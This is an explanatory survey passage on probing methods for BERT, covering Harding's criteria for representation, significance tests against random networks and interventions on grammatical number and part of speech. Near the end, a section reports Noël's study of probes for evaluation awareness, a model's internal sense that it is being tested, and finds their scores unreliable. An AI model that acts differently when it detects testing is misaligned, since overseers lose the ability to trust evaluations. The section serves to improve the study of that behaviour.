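In machine learning, any internal vector counts as a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word in a stronger sense from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which a system's representations help to explain what it does. Harding is a philosopher who also worked on the 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues changed the number information in an LSTM. The paper proposes three criteria for saying that a model's vectors represent a property:

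- Information: the vectors carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a vector can, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly.

A probe satisfies the information criterion if its loss on new examples is below some threshold. This definition is more lenient than Belinkov's advice because it sets no baseline, although Harding gives baselines a role in deciding which probes are plausible.

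The use criterion requires an intervention a that changes a vector h and meets two conditions:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every plausible probe g of the target property

D_KL( g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h)) ) ≈ 0 for every plausible probe g′ of any other property

The first condition means the probes' predictions about the target property become less certain. If a number probe's probabilities change from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.6 and 0.4, their entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. The second condition means the predictions about other properties stay almost the same. The conditions cover every plausible probe because nobody knows exactly how BERT's later layers use a vector, and an intervention that makes one probe's predictions less certain might not remove the information those layers use.

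No experiment can test every probe and every other property. Harding therefore treats the conditions as an ideal, which researchers can approximate by training several probes for each property and choosing the other properties to test rival explanations. How closely an experiment must meet the conditions depends on what the researchers want to explain.

The intervention must also make the model's output worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues *The man with the children* with *is* at a probability of 99% and *are* at 1%. If an intervention on grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model probably used number. If it changes the output to *was* at 99% and *were* at 1%, the prediction may be wrong, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural. Measuring only the overall drop in accuracy would not separate these two results.

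Misrepresentation matters because researchers often want to explain a model's mistakes. In an invented example from Harding's paper, BERT has been fine-tuned to judge grammaticality and wrongly rejects *John danced waltzes across the room*. A possible explanation is that BERT represented *waltzes* as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the vector that encodes *waltzes* so that it represents a noun, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether BERT now rates the sentence as more acceptable. If it doesn't, the explanation fails for that vector.

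Ravfogel and colleagues' work on relative clauses comes close to such a test. In sentences that BERT had got wrong, changing the masked verb's encoding to mark it as outside the relative clause made errors less likely. This suggests that BERT had partly treated the verb as belonging to the clause. The part-of-speech experiments on BERT include no comparable correction.

Harding also accepts that there may be no definite answer about which of two properties the vectors represent if the two are so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without the other. This could turn out to be true of part of speech and word frequency.

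### Statistical tests and rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers treat explanations of neural networks as statistical estimates. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the large number of tests. The paper recommends running an interpretability method on random networks as well, to see whether it finds something there.

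For a probe, this means training it on the real BERT and again on B copies with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as BERT) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random copies match BERT's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 copies can be enough for significance at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21.

The paper applied this test to BERT-base, using 100 random copies for comparison. With 500 sentences, part-of-speech probes did significantly better on BERT-base than on the random copies only in the middle layers. With 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment did not do significantly better on BERT-base at any layer, although their results were well above chance at every layer.

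The paper warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information is already available from the words themselves and is still present after they pass through a network with random weights. The result also differs from that of Ray Choudhury and Kalra, who used other data and found that linear probes did far better with the trained BERT than with a random copy. With only 500 sentences, the lack of a significant difference in the outer layers is weak evidence that training made none, so the size of the difference is worth reporting as well as the p-value.

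More generally, the paper argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same experiments. It illustrates this with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting either A or B to 0 never changes the output, because the other unit still carries the information. A researcher who only switched off one unit at a time might therefore conclude that the network uses neither. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 does change the output, which shows that the network uses A.

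Information removed from one word's vector at an early layer of BERT may still reach the output through other words. This is a reason to use replacement as well as removal, and to be cautious when a removal has no effect. The last layer is simpler because the output layer receives only the altered vector.

*Dead Salmons* asks researchers to state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, how much the result varies with random seeds and datasets, and which rival explanations remain. It also asks them to say whether their claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. These requirements go further than Belinkov's, particularly on uncertainty, but the paper exempts exploratory work that aims to generate hypotheses.

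### The evidence each claim requires

The following table combines these recommendations with the problems that came up in the experiments on BERT.

| Claim about a property | Evidence required | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is decodable | A probe beats a stated baseline on new examples. Good baselines include static word vectors and a random network. | The probe may infer the property from information about neighbouring words. |
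| It is easy to extract | The probe also needs little complexity or training data compared with a probe on the baseline. | The result may not hold for another type of probe or another amount of data. |
| The model uses it in this task | An intervention changes the property and little else, and affects the output in the expected way and more than a random change of the same size does. | The effect may come from a correlated property. |
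| It explains this behaviour | Interventions change the named behaviour in a direction predicted in advance, tests rule out rival properties, and the result holds for new sentences and, if the claim is general, for other training runs. | The real cause may be a property that nobody tested. |

A model's later layers can use information encoded in a form that a simple probe cannot decode, as Tamkin and colleagues' work on fine-tuning suggests.

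An explanation needs a more specific target than "BERT's grammar". For example, BERT might assign a higher probability to *arrive* than to *arrives* in sentences like *The letters from Paris ___ late*, where the subject is plural but the noun next to the gap is singular. Specifying the behaviour determines which sentences to test and which output to measure.

If the subject's number explains this preference, changing the number to singular should make *arrives* more likely and *arrive* less likely. The change should have much less effect on choices that don't depend on number, such as *late* or *early* at the end of the sentence. Predicting the direction in advance makes it harder to mistake general damage for an effect of number.

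The grammatical number of *Paris* or the frequency of the verb could also explain the model's choice of verb form. A researcher could test the first explanation by changing the encoding of *Paris* from singular to plural and checking that the verb stays the same. They could test the second by using many verbs, including some whose singular form is more frequent. The reliability scores of Canby and colleagues help because they measure how much an intervention on the subject also disturbs the number of another noun.

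Tests of an intervention should use new sentences that differ in structure as well as vocabulary. If the intervention works only on sentences made from one template, BERT may be relying on something peculiar to that template.

Experiments on one copy of BERT are enough to explain why that copy prefers *arrive*, but explaining why BERT's training procedure produces models with this preference requires several copies trained from different random starting points, since they might solve the same problem in different ways. Tests on other architectures, such as Hanna and colleagues' on RoBERTa, show how widely a result holds, but they can't replace repeated training of the same model.

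Even with all this evidence, the explanation would be partial. It would show that BERT's choice of verb depends on the subject's number, but not how earlier layers identified *letters* as the subject.

### Probing and linguistic competence

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge under limits such as memory. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) considers it premature to dismiss language models as models of performance only, as some critics do, but also warns against inferring competence directly from test scores.

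Scores can mislead, since a model may succeed through shortcuts or fail because the test puts it at a disadvantage. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that the language model GPT-2-XL performed below chance on agreement in nested sentences such as *The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...*. The people in the comparison had received training and feedback, but the model had not. Another model, Chinchilla, did better than people on even the hardest sentences when Lampinen first gave it several example sentences.

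Millière concludes that high probe accuracy on new examples suggests the model's vectors encode the information. Although probing looks inside the model, this result doesn't establish competence. A description of competence should identify the knowledge a speaker uses to produce and understand sentences, and probes don't distinguish that knowledge from information that is merely present. Ravichander and colleagues' networks, for example, also encoded information that was useless for their task.

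Millière sees more promise in causal interventions and in experiments that carefully control a model's training data. These could help test hypotheses about how people acquire language and what they know about it. BERT is not well suited to questions about acquisition, because it learned from far more words than a child hears, but it is better suited to studying which structures a trained model uses.

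### Three claims about BERT

The evidence supports the claim that BERT encodes phrase boundaries if "encodes" means that a probe can decode them, since Elazar and colleagues' probes beat the majority baseline by about 25 points. But that baseline is weak, and a probe could learn from the neighbouring words that a phrase often starts after a verb or preposition. Tests with static vectors for the neighbouring words, and with random networks, would show how much BERT adds beyond such cues.

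By Harding's criteria, the evidence doesn't establish that BERT's last layer represents phrase boundaries, because removing the boundary information had no clear effect on BERT's predictions. Researchers who write "encodes" should say whether they mean that a probe can recover the information or that the model uses it.

The evidence that BERT uses part of speech to predict words is considerably better, because with all three removal methods, removing information about coarse parts of speech harmed its predictions more than random removal did. A cautious version of the claim is that BERT's predictions depend on information closely tied to part of speech.

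The remaining alternative explanation is word frequency, because some of the worst-affected words, such as determiners, are also very common. An experiment could separate frequency from part of speech by switching the encoding at a gap from determiner to preposition. Changing part of speech should consistently favour *of* over *the*, whereas changing only frequency should not, because both classes contain very frequent words. The same experiment would come closer to explaining a particular behaviour, such as BERT's preference for *the* before a noun.

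The claim that BERT processes language as a pipeline requires later stages to depend on the results of earlier ones. The order in which properties become decodable is only indirect evidence that they do.

Harding's framework suggests a more direct experiment. An explanation should predict how changing one property affects the output and what probes can read about other properties at later layers. If BERT processes parts of speech first, changing a word's part of speech in a low layer should produce matching changes in the dependencies or semantic roles that probes find higher up. Changing a semantic role should have little or no effect on the part-of-speech labels that probes find at later layers, because a strict pipeline passes information in one direction. Without such results, the pipeline remains a hypothesis and cannot explain BERT's predictions.

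### How far practice has followed

Better removal methods have been slow to spread. In a footnote, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report searching Google Scholar for papers since 2024 that mention neither LEACE nor mean projection. They found 125 that cite INLP and 59 that cite the original amnesic probing study. Some of these papers also used INLP.

These counts show that many researchers still discuss amnesic probing without mentioning its main technical correction, but not how many experiments are affected. A paper may cite INLP only as background, some papers may appear in both counts, and the footnote doesn't include the number of papers that did mention the newer methods. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection, which is quicker to compute, and adding LEACE if the controls reveal a problem. They also want every amnesic probing study to include the random-direction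 and gold-label controls.

Similar problems have appeared in work on newer models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Researchers build such a probe as in mean projection, by subtracting the average vector for ordinary prompts from the average for prompts that announce a test. They then measure how well this direction separates new test prompts from ordinary requests and compare scores across models.

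Noël kept the task text the same and paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of presenting an ordinary request. Across the 36 pairs, the correlation between model size and probe score on four sizes of Qwen2.5 ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether scores rise or fall with model size, and the choice of wording could have produced either result.

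Noël measured reliability with a coefficient from 0 to 1, where 0.80 is a conventional target for comparing models. With one combination of wordings, the coefficient was 0.018. An unlimited number of test items would raise it to only 0.021, while an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates are based on just four models. In two other model families, the correlation also changed sign with the wording, but the reliability figures differed considerably.

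The test set was also flawed because a classifier that only counted words could separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly (0.993, where 0.5 is chance). Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task by randomly shuffling the labels used to construct the direction. The resulting directions should contain no information about evaluation, yet they reached 70% to 116% of the scores that one earlier study had published. According to Noël, researchers had not applied the standards of linguistic probing to this kind of probe. The results show that these scores are a poor way to compare evaluation awareness, though models may still have it.

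Linguistic probes on BERT usually take their labels from annotated sentences and don't depend on the wording of a prompt in this way. But the choice of sentences can have a similar effect, as Slobodkin and colleagues found when they changed the mix of context lengths.

### What plain probing is still good for

A study that uses probes only to describe a model doesn't need to meet the standard for a causal explanation. Belinkov defends probing as a way to find out which fine-grained properties are available in otherwise opaque vectors. With suitable controls, probing can also show that a property is easier to extract from one model than from another. This is useful to a developer building a system on frozen vectors, because the system must extract the information much as a probe does.

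Such comparisons apply to extraction, not to general linguistic ability, which Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest developers should test directly.

Probing can also suggest hypotheses for interventions to test. Its main limitation is that researchers have to choose which properties to probe for beforehand, usually from existing annotated datasets, most of which are in English. Michael, Botha and Tenney tried to avoid this by letting a probe form its own groups of examples. Some groups matched familiar distinctions, such as whether something is a person, and others matched categories that common datasets don't label.

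Probe results have occasionally led to better systems, although Belinkov found few examples. Earlier work, some based on probes, suggested that lower layers handle local relationships and higher layers handle more distant ones. Cao and colleagues used this idea to redesign a question-answering model so that its lower layers process the question and the passage separately and its higher layers process them together. They didn't need to prove that the original model worked this way, because they could measure the speed and accuracy of the new one directly.
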